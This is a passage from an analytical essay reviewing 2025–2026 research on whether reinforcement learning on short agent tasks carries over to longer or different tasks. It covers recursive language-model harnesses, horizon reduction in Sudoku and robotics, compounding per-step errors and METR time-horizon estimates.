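The experiment leaves several explanations open. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful rollouts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model, and they didn't measure the effects of fine-tuning and RL separately. Kimi's office work may have shown good habits it had learned from coding, in which case imitation could account for much of the transfer. The RL stage also gave unsuccessful rollouts some reward for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may come from the model trying harder. The researchers trained only one model, once, and didn't compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of training on coding.

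Second and third passes through the same 363 tasks made the model worse, which the researchers take as a sign that new tasks would help more than repetition.

In a later Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using RL alone, so imitation can't explain the gains. The reward was the fraction of requested features that worked, or zero if the model broke any existing feature it had to preserve. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks tested, four of which appeared after the training tasks were collected, though these benchmarks were closer to the training tasks than those in the earlier study. *CodeMidas* (2026) likewise reports that RL on one set of coding environments improved results on five outside benchmarks, including code translation and building whole programs.

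Some of the habits in the Surge AI study look quite general. In one task, the model had to write a program to decompress files, but had no standard tool for checking the output. The trained model first wrote its own compressor, then used it to make test files and checked that the program could recover the originals. No training task involved compression, but every one had a hidden grader, so the model always had to find its own evidence that its work was correct.

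### Learning to recover by imitation

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test a similar idea without RL in *AREX-2*. They suppose that improving a solution over many rounds is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the subject, so a model could learn it wherever feedback is plentiful and use it elsewhere. They trained a model with SFT on long rollouts in machine learning and competitive programming, then tested it on web research.

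They divide this skill into two parts. If *r̄* is the average gain from a productive round and *T*\* is the number of rounds that remain productive, the total improvement is roughly

*r̄* × *T*\*.

A model that makes good revisions but stops after two rounds has a high *r̄* and a low *T*\*. A model that keeps going for days without improving anything scores low on both, so persistence in this sense requires more than continuing to act.

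To raise *T*\*, the researchers kept whole rollouts that ended well, including their failed experiments and abandoned approaches. They trained the model to imitate the diagnosis and repair that followed a failure, but not the failure itself. Standard SFT data often includes only successful solutions, so it has few examples of recovery.

The resulting model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web. An earlier AREX model with 122 billion parameters scored 82.5%. With a budget of about 140 model calls per question, the new model led by more than 12 points. The new training data contained no web research, so Qian and colleagues interpret this as transfer from programming to research.

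This conclusion is too strong. The *AREX-2* model was also trained on the older models' web-research data, so research wasn't new to it. Its base model was Qwen3.8-27B rather than the earlier 122-billion-parameter one, and may have been better at research from the start. *AREX-2* doesn't report results for Qwen3.8-27B trained on the old research data alone, which would settle the question. It does report a fair comparison on machine-learning tasks, where training raised the score from 68.2 to 81.8 with the same base model, reference notes and number of rounds. That shows the method works in a domain the model was trained on, but not that the skill transfers. The training was also SFT, so the result is weak evidence about what RL would teach.

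### Tasks that can't be attempted a thousand times

Patel's main objection to the bet is that a task with a checkable result may still be useless for this kind of training. Developers must also be able to run it many times from the same starting point, a property he calls "grindability". Coding tasks have it, because code is easy to copy. Buying something on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding.

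Surge AI ran into this problem on a small scale. It discarded 27 of its original 430 office tasks because they relied on outside services that limited requests or because they didn't run the same way every time.

Developers can build copies of websites and office programs, and Patel expects rapid progress on computer use once models can build accurate copies themselves. But he doubts the same approach will work for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Each attempt takes months or years in the real world, and nobody can replay it a thousand times to learn which decision mattered.

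A defender of the bet can reply that this is why general habits matter. If a model learns to plan and recover on tasks that are easy to simulate, nobody needs to simulate an election. The office study supports this a little, because the model got better at coding without practising it, but coding is also easy to simulate. Every benchmark in these studies has to give different models the same tasks under similar conditions, so they all leave out the one-off undertakings Patel has in mind. Patel calls the question open, and asks whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a fully general agent.

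He adds that even an agent that learned much on the job would lose what it learned at the end of the session unless developers found a way to put it into the model's weights. This matters for a single long project only if the project outgrows the context window, but it matters a lot for an agent expected to improve from one project to the next.

### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Patel (2025) had earlier argued, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the laboratories' behaviour is evidence against the bet. They were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, this spending is wasted. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do 95% of knowledge-work jobs, isn't close.

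The first of two replies Patel considers is that the laboratories only need RL to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn properly. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, yet laboratories train for that too.

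The other reply is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks its proponents underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this would be easy to train for. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for every such detail, and the details may differ between laboratories.

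Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility, made more plausible by the office study, that a laboratory buys spreadsheet tasks partly to teach a model to keep track of a goal and check its work. Those habits would be worth paying for even if the model never opened another spreadsheet, so the spending doesn't show that laboratories expect poor generalisation. The macrophage example is harder to answer, because an agent can have good working habits without knowing what cells look like on a particular laboratory's slides. The habits might lead it to ask for labelled examples and compare them carefully, but that doesn't settle whether it could learn the distinction within a session.

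### From more kinds of task to longer ones

Ruthenis argued that long tasks are hard because an agent's own earlier decisions put it in situations unlike anything in its training. If he is right, transfer between different kinds of tasks is good evidence about transfer to longer ones, since habits that carry over from spreadsheets to software might also carry over to the third week of a database migration. But if agents fail at long tasks because those tasks require skills that shorter ones never exercise, RL on short tasks won't reinforce those skills, however varied the tasks are.

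The tasks in most of these experiments are also short. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* allowed at most 20 turns in its tests, and even Surge AI's office tasks usually took no more than about 40.

The main exception is SWE-Marathon, one of the six benchmarks in Surge AI's coding study. Its tasks involve building complete software systems, some of which experts estimate would take a person up to 400 hours. The training set contained nothing on that scale. RL raised the number of tasks completed from one to five out of 20. This is consistent with length transfer, but a gain of four tasks in a single run could easily be luck. The tasks also differed in kind from the training tasks, and the agent used an unfamiliar harness, so length wasn't the only thing that changed.

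A better score on a large task also does not show that the model can sustain a longer chain of decisions. On DeepSWE, another of the six benchmarks, Mehta and colleagues found that the typical rollout shortened from 150 steps to 98 after training. The untrained model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so much of what RL taught it there was apparently how to finish work it could already nearly complete.

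Some evidence also suggests that a trained model could handle much harder versions of familiar tasks and still do poorly on unfamiliar ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training the 7B model on the easier half of WebShop raised its score on the harder half from 17 to 78, while its average gain in unseen environments was about 3 points. The researchers sorted the WebShop tasks by how often the untrained model failed them, not by length, so this isn't a test of transfer to longer tasks.

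## The view that long tasks become learnable when broken into familiar steps

Zhang and Khattab argue that the harness can turn a long project into a series of familiar tasks, so a model that can handle harder versions of familiar tasks, but not unfamiliar ones, could still complete it. On their view, success at a long task depends less on how much RL a model has had than on whether each decision resembles one it has already been trained to make. A two-week database migration may be unlike anything in the model's training, but it includes familiar steps, such as checking whether two columns contain the same dates. If the harness only sends the model small requests like this, the model never has to deal with the migration as a whole.

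A harness can break a long task into familiar steps because it controls what the model sees, how the work is divided and where intermediate results go, as shashikant86 explains in *RLM Code*. *How good is your harness?* estimates that choosing the best harness improves Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores about as much as choosing the best model. Dividing up the work may not be the reason, since harnesses also differ in their tools and prompts.

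### Inside a recursive language model

Zhang and Khattab's main example is the recursive language model (RLM), which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models*. Suppose a user wants to know how many emails in a huge archive contain a link. Normally, the whole archive would go into the model's context window, if it fitted. An RLM works differently:

1. The harness opens a Python session and stores the archive there as a variable.
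2. It tells the model how long the archive is, how it begins and how to read parts of it, but doesn't show it the full text.
3. The model writes code. It might print one email to see the format, then write a loop that cuts the archive into chunks and asks another copy of the model to count the emails with links in each.
4. Each copy reads only its own chunk and returns only its count, which the code stores.
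5. The harness runs the code and shows the first model a short extract of whatever the code printed. The model can then write more code.
6. Once the code puts a value in a variable called Final, the harness returns that value as the answer.

The model that writes the code is the root model. A copy can also act as a root model and divide its chunk further. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the arrangement as a stack of frames, where the running model reads only the top frame. The copy that reads the 900th chunk therefore has no more text to read than the copy that reads the first.

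Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the root model, which made calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. They didn't train either model for the harness. For comparison, they ran GPT-5 alone and in OpenCode, an existing coding agent, with the input saved in a file.

| Method | Code questions | Web research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
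| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM that can't call other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the web research test because the inputs were far too long for its context window of 272,000 tokens. OpenCode did slightly better than an RLM with one level of calls on this test and on the code questions, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping the input outside the window. The case for recursion is much stronger on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in the input. GPT-5 scored almost nothing there even though the inputs fitted easily into its window, while the RLM could write a loop over the pairs.

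### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Zhang and Khattab's 2026 post uses training experiments to argue that training on short tasks helps with long ones, which none of those scores shows. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) reports their claim that an RLM can handle inputs 8 to 32 times as long as the ones it trained on, because no single call gets long. They also claim that a strategy learned in one subject carries over to others that divide up in the same way.

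Ben Burtenshaw reproduced both effects on a small scale. According to Hurley, he trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 32,000-token inputs from TREC, a collection of questions to classify. The skill carried over to 256,000-token TREC inputs and to 128,000-token inputs about spam. The earlier *Recursive Language Models* also included a training experiment, but it used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 rollouts by a 480-billion-parameter one, and its scores on the four kinds of task above rose by a median of 28%. They focused on teaching the root model to handle the Python session and launch calls, because answering a short call is much like ordinary reasoning, which the model could already do.

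These results are good evidence about longer inputs but much weaker evidence about longer chains of decisions. Suppose each call reads 8,000 tokens. A 32,000-token archive takes 4 calls and a 256,000-token archive takes 32, but none of those calls depends on another. The root model can write the same loop for both, and only a few of its steps depend on each other: look at the format, divide the archive, and add up the counts. The RLM experiments mainly vary the number of tokens rather than the number of steps, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that researchers often confuse the two.

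*Reasoning Cache* comes closer to testing a longer chain. It replaces one continuous stretch of reasoning with repeated rounds that rely on the model summarising what it has worked out. Models trained this way with short-horizon RL could extend their reasoning to about ten times the lengths seen in training. Length is still measured in tokens, but each round builds on the one before, so the rounds have to run in order, whereas the chunks of an archive can be processed at the same time.

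Whether a harness can make step 400 of a chain look like step 4 depends on how much the model still needs to know about earlier steps. A chess position shows nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move, so a model could start afresh at every turn. In the migration, the right action in the second week may depend on why the agent renamed a table on the third day. The harness can keep the call short only if the notes include that reason.

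### The same puzzles with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in how many dependent actions a solution took. This is close to the test that Gwern had looked for and couldn't find.

The tasks were Sudoku, shopping on a simulated website, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way so that one car can escape. The agent filled in the 9×9 Sudoku grid one cell at a time, so leaving more cells empty made the task longer. According to LabIndex, which catalogues AI research, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on two commercial ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

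Requiring more moves was enough to destabilise training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the work, performance improved steadily on the shorter puzzles but suddenly collapsed on the longer ones. The collapse came at the third and fourth levels of difficulty, which had about 20 to 30 empty cells.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning long tasks to exploration and credit assignment. If an agent makes each move correctly 90% of the time, and one wrong move ruins the puzzle, it will complete a 30-move puzzle in about 4% of attempts, so most attempts receive no reward. And when an agent gets only the last move wrong, training on the single final score makes all 30 moves less likely, including the 29 correct ones.

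They then shortened the tasks without making the puzzles any easier. In one method, they let the agent bundle moves, for instance by filling three cells in one turn. In the other, they rewarded the agent for reaching subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box. Both methods stabilised training and improved results on the long puzzles. WisPaper adds that bundles worked better when the agent could choose their size, because a fixed size can force it to make more moves at once than it should.

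Bundling moves does not by itself make the agent more likely to solve a puzzle. An agent that makes each move correctly 90% of the time gets three in a row right 73% of the time, so it completes ten bundles of three exactly as often as thirty single moves, about 4% of the time. If each whole bundle were 90% reliable, the agent would finish 35% of the puzzles. The benefit must therefore come partly from having fewer chances to make mistakes that occur once per turn rather than once per cell, such as misreading the board, or from sharing the final score among ten decisions instead of thirty.

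LabIndex reports that artificially restoring the extra steps during training eventually brought the collapse back. The rules of Sudoku hadn't changed, so the cause seems to have been the number of decisions rather than the agent's understanding of the puzzle.

Models trained with the reduced horizon also did better on puzzles longer than those they had trained on, a result Kim and colleagues call "horizon generalization". WisPaper gives the example of a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve puzzles with 45, and attributes this to greater accuracy at each step. This is transfer to longer tasks, with length measured in dependent moves rather than tokens.

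The extension is modest, however. A 45-cell puzzle is 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as the training puzzles, so at three cells to a bundle it takes 15 decisions instead of 7 to 10. By contrast, a two-week migration takes 80 times as many working hours as a one-hour conversion task.

The puzzles were also unusually well suited to this approach, because a Sudoku board contains everything the agent needs for its next move and a program can check any move immediately. Models that handled longer puzzles still struggled with ones that needed an unfamiliar technique, according to WisPaper. One example is the X-Wing, which compares two rows to rule out a number elsewhere. More practice at filling cells doesn't teach this technique, so the result supports transfer only to tasks with more steps of a familiar kind.

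Another group's Sudoku experiments suggest that the training algorithm is part of the problem. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. On the 15-move puzzles, an agent trained with a version of GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on. An agent trained with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the model's weights and moves towards those that score well, stayed close to the minimum. But the GRPO agent also sampled words more randomly during training, which may account for some of the unnecessary turns. If a different algorithm can keep rollouts short, horizon reduction may be only one of several ways to prevent the collapse.

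*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from supervised fine-tuning. After training on four-step workflows, Qwen3-1.7B completed every four-step workflow in the test in each of five separate training runs. But it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones.

Accumulated mistakes can't fully explain this. The researchers also gave the model a correct record of all the earlier steps and asked only for the next action. Beyond the fourth step, it chose correctly 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% of the time in sixteen-step ones. So the individual decisions had become harder even without earlier mistakes. The longer workflows had also produced more and larger files by that point, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the files from that of the number of steps. Either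 way, the steps no longer resembled the ones in training. That fits Zhang and Khattab's diagnosis quite well, and it suggests that steps don't automatically stay familiar as tasks get longer.

### A precursor in simulated robotics

Horizon reduction was already an idea in robotics. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether enough data alone would let RL solve long tasks. They studied offline RL, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and makes no attempts of its own.

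The tasks were simulated. A robot arm had to move a series of cubes or solve a button puzzle called Lights Out on one of two grid sizes, and a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Park and colleagues recorded up to a billion transitions, each a single action and its result, for every environment, while earlier work had typically used a million. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the algorithms exact positions instead of camera images.

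None of the four standard algorithms tested solved all four tasks. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%, and every algorithm failed completely on the hardest cube task, which has eight cubes. A model 35 times larger didn't fix this. The same algorithms solved versions with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way, so they could learn to move a cube.

Park and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way many of these algorithms learn. The algorithms estimate how good each situation is by adjusting that estimate towards the estimate for the next situation. An error near the goal therefore passes back through earlier situations one at a time, and more errors accumulate at each step.

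To isolate this effect, the researchers built a "combination lock", a row of states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time with one that looks 64 steps ahead. With 4,096 states, the one-step algorithm has to pass information through a chain of 4,096 estimates, while the other needs only 64. As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step algorithm's performance fell faster than the 64-step algorithm's.

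Looking further ahead also helped on the robot tasks. The best results generally came from SHARSA, which Park and colleagues designed to shorten both the chain of estimates and the sequence of decisions the robot has to learn.

This supports the view that length can block learning even when data is plentiful, but it doesn't show that training on short tasks carries over to long ones. Park and colleagues removed test goals that might have required the robot to go beyond its training data. The mechanism is also only partly relevant to language models. When a coding agent learns from an outcome reward, every step can receive the final score directly, without a chain of estimates in which errors could build up. Kim and colleagues found a similar collapse in language models but explain it differently.

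### When nobody knows the parts

The parts of a Sudoku puzzle are its empty cells, which are known from the start, and the researchers could see in advance that a 3×3 box makes a sensible subgoal. In many long projects, some of the parts have to be discovered. Suppose the company in the migration example has an old billing program that writes to the database only on the last day of the month. A model could easily redirect the program in a few minutes if asked, but this step isn't in the plan because nobody remembers that the program exists.

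An agent may be able to do every part of a task without knowing what the parts are. For example, it might be able to copy a table, compare two files and redirect a program, but not know that a particular migration requires the redirect. It also can't find the right plan by trying combinations. If it has 20 operations available at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences. To pick a good one, it needs to understand the project, and skill at the separate operations doesn't provide that understanding.

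LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark by Motwani and colleagues, is based on the premise that models fail at problems composed of smaller ones they can solve in isolation. Frontier models scored below 10% on it when Zhang discussed it in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, but Zhang questions this conclusion. In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (2026), Zhang, Li and Khattab argue that existing models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. The objection is that even models this capable have to be managed, and managing them may be the harder skill.

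A bad division of the work can also go unnoticed, because every call may return a correct answer. Hurley gives an example in which Alice and Bob sent the emails in one chunk of an archive, and Alice, Carol and Bob sent those in the next. Adding the counts for each chunk gives the correct number of emails that contain a link. But adding the numbers of senders gives 2 + 3 = 5, when only 3 people wrote emails. The plan is wrong for the second question, even though both the plan and the individual calls look familiar.

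Hurley tested whether training for the RLM harness makes this mistake more common. A 30-billion-parameter model counted people wrongly in this way in 3 of 26 attempts, both with the training and without it. Its accuracy was less informative because, by one measure, the training hurt the people-counting task relative to the link-counting one by 8 percentage points with one random seed and 46 with another. Hurley concludes that the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the problem, partly because nobody checked whether the root model had treated the two tasks as alike.

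*Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* finds that breaking a task into more subgoals can lower the final success rate, and that a harness that specifies only the opening steps can beat one that specifies the whole workflow. This makes sense if the agent learns what the task involves by doing it. A detailed plan made on the first day leaves out the billing program, and an agent that follows the plan closely may never find it.

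The best reply to the objection is that dividing up a project is itself a short task. A manager can break a year's work into assignments in an afternoon and revise them every week. If models can learn other tasks that take an afternoon, it's not clear why they couldn't learn this one. The plan doesn't have to be right at the start, as long as the agent keeps checking for what it has missed. RLMs already do some of this, since the root model looks at part of the input before dividing up the rest, and no programmer specifies how. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* extends the idea from single calls to whole agents, with a parent agent writing the script that assigns the work.

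RL can also train the ability to break a task into steps. *HiMAC* (2026) uses a high-level policy that sets subgoals and a low-level one that carries them out. On Sokoban, the high-level policy learned to break the box-pushing into a chain of subgoals. The paper reports that it was important to keep the two policies' learning separate. Otherwise, a careless move could give a good plan a bad score, and the high-level policy learned more slowly and made worse plans.

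I think this reply answers the claim that planning must be beyond a model trained on short tasks, but it leaves a problem for training. A plan that takes an afternoon to write may take a year to test. In Sokoban, a planner can test its subgoals within minutes and try again from the same position, but the manager who forgot the billing program doesn't find out until the end of the month. A laboratory would have to train planners on projects small enough to run many times, perhaps migrations in which a forgotten program fails within the hour. A model might learn from these to search for forgotten programs before it starts, which would be just as useful in a two-week migration. But it might also learn to expect anything it has forgotten to show up within the hour, which may not happen in a longer project.

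## Whether a long task is only many short ones

A long task may be hard only because it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If so, a laboratory could train the model on short tasks to make each step more reliable, and the model would then do better on longer tasks too.

The simplest model of this idea assumes that a task has *h* dependent steps, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*^*h*. The longest task that the model finishes at a rate *q* is therefore

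*h* = ln *q* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps half the time, or 22 steps 80% of the time. With *p* = 0.999, these lengths rise to about 693 and 223. Single-step accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point, yet the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon, and another quarter of a point doubles it again. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions to argue that language models of the current kind were "doomed", because the chance of avoiding every mistake shrinks exponentially with length. The formula can support either conclusion, depending on how close *p* can get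 to 1.

The formula assumes that step 400 is no harder than step 4, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If it held for real tasks, RL on short tasks would carry over to longer ones almost automatically.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models execute a long task when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. The knowledge was a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The plan was given one word per turn, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

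They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models generally lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first step. Since the task needs no outside knowledge, the extra size seems to have made them more consistent.

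Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because the model was seeing its own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate later in the task than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect in this condition. But adding errors to the record lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pre-training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full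 of mistakes. They also found the effect in more realistic agent tasks, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

So mistakes aren't independent, at least for models that answer without reasoning. The simple formula overestimates how well such models do, because their first mistake raises the chance of a second. Motwani and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on chains of problems is lower than it would be if errors were independent.

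The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL had trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the text. If so, RL fixed a weakness on long tasks without training on this task. But the models also couldn't see their earlier reasoning, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. This explanation is plausible because hiding the earlier turns from models without reasoning also reduced the problem. Hiding earlier turns isn't always an option for an agent moving a database, because it may need to know what it did last week.

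In another experiment, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 1,900.

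This reliability is impressive, but a model can add numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, so the 2,176 additions need not each depend on the one before. Sinha and colleagues also say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Newer models have improved at work they have to plan themselves. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 11 hours 59 minutes.

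### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't come with a count of their steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its probability of success on a task of length *t* is then

S(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*),

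where *T* is both the agent's half-life and its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for six agents. It fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did no formal statistical comparison and called the results suggestive.

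The half-life model didn't fit people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that the data combine people of different ability. The most able could account for most of the successes on long tasks even if each person had a constant failure rate.

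### The gap between 50% and 80%

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% time horizon (the length of task it completes four times out of five) should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for four Claude models all give lower ratios.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
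| Claude Opus 4.5, old task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

For Opus 4.5, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. Opus 4.5 completes some long tasks but fails short ones more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

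These ratios are less precise than they look. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The old suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR later increased that number to 31. METR also reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the curve's steepness. If a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

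Rare failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR's curve puts the failure rate on such tasks near zero, so even a few failures flatten it. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt on a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from about 0.09 to more than 0.2, although the results on longer tasks were unchanged.

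Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. Correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers both figures very uncertain. For Opus 4.5, that would raise the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon only to about 0.16. Measurement problems could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

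Hamilton (2026) tried a curve that lets the failure rate change with length,

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and this is Ord's half-life curve. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, much closer to METR's recent figures. He interpreted this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task.

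In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant half-life because of Hamilton's results. But he was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models', since the large gap between its two horizons had led him to expect a κ closer to that of humans. He also warned that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, even though Hamilton's predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

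### When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

The gap between the horizons can arise when some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Ord mentioned this in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. On tasks of 44 minutes, the agent completes about 60% of the hard ones and nearly all the easy ones, which gives 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 54 minutes, it completes about 97% of the easy ones but fails nearly all the hard ones, which gives 50% overall. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

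METR's data show that tasks do vary in this way. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task near its horizon, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Jonas Moss tried to measure the effect in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss estimated that a leading model would succeed 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of about 6 minutes, or on a task of about 110 minutes if its difficulty was average for its length. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already includes the easy and hard tasks at each length, so they saw no reason for the true figure to be so far below 42 minutes. A statistician who works with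 METR had estimated 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for differences in difficulty.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a success curve alone can't settle whether a long task is only many short ones. In a simulation where each task had a constant failure rate but difficulty varied between tasks, Hamilton's method gave a κ of 0.53, which looks like a falling failure rate. If difficulty varies enough, even a failure rate that rises during each task can produce the same curve as one that falls.

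Repeated attempts give more information about whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as it is to succeed once at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. This also holds for the average over all tasks, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. The length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice should then be half its ordinary 50% horizon. It should be more than half if the failure rate rises during a task, and less than half if the rate falls.

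Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling failure rate. For the five leading models on the old suite, the estimates suggested a rising rate. On the new suite, nine of ten leading models showed a rise when all tasks were included, but none did when the analysis used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

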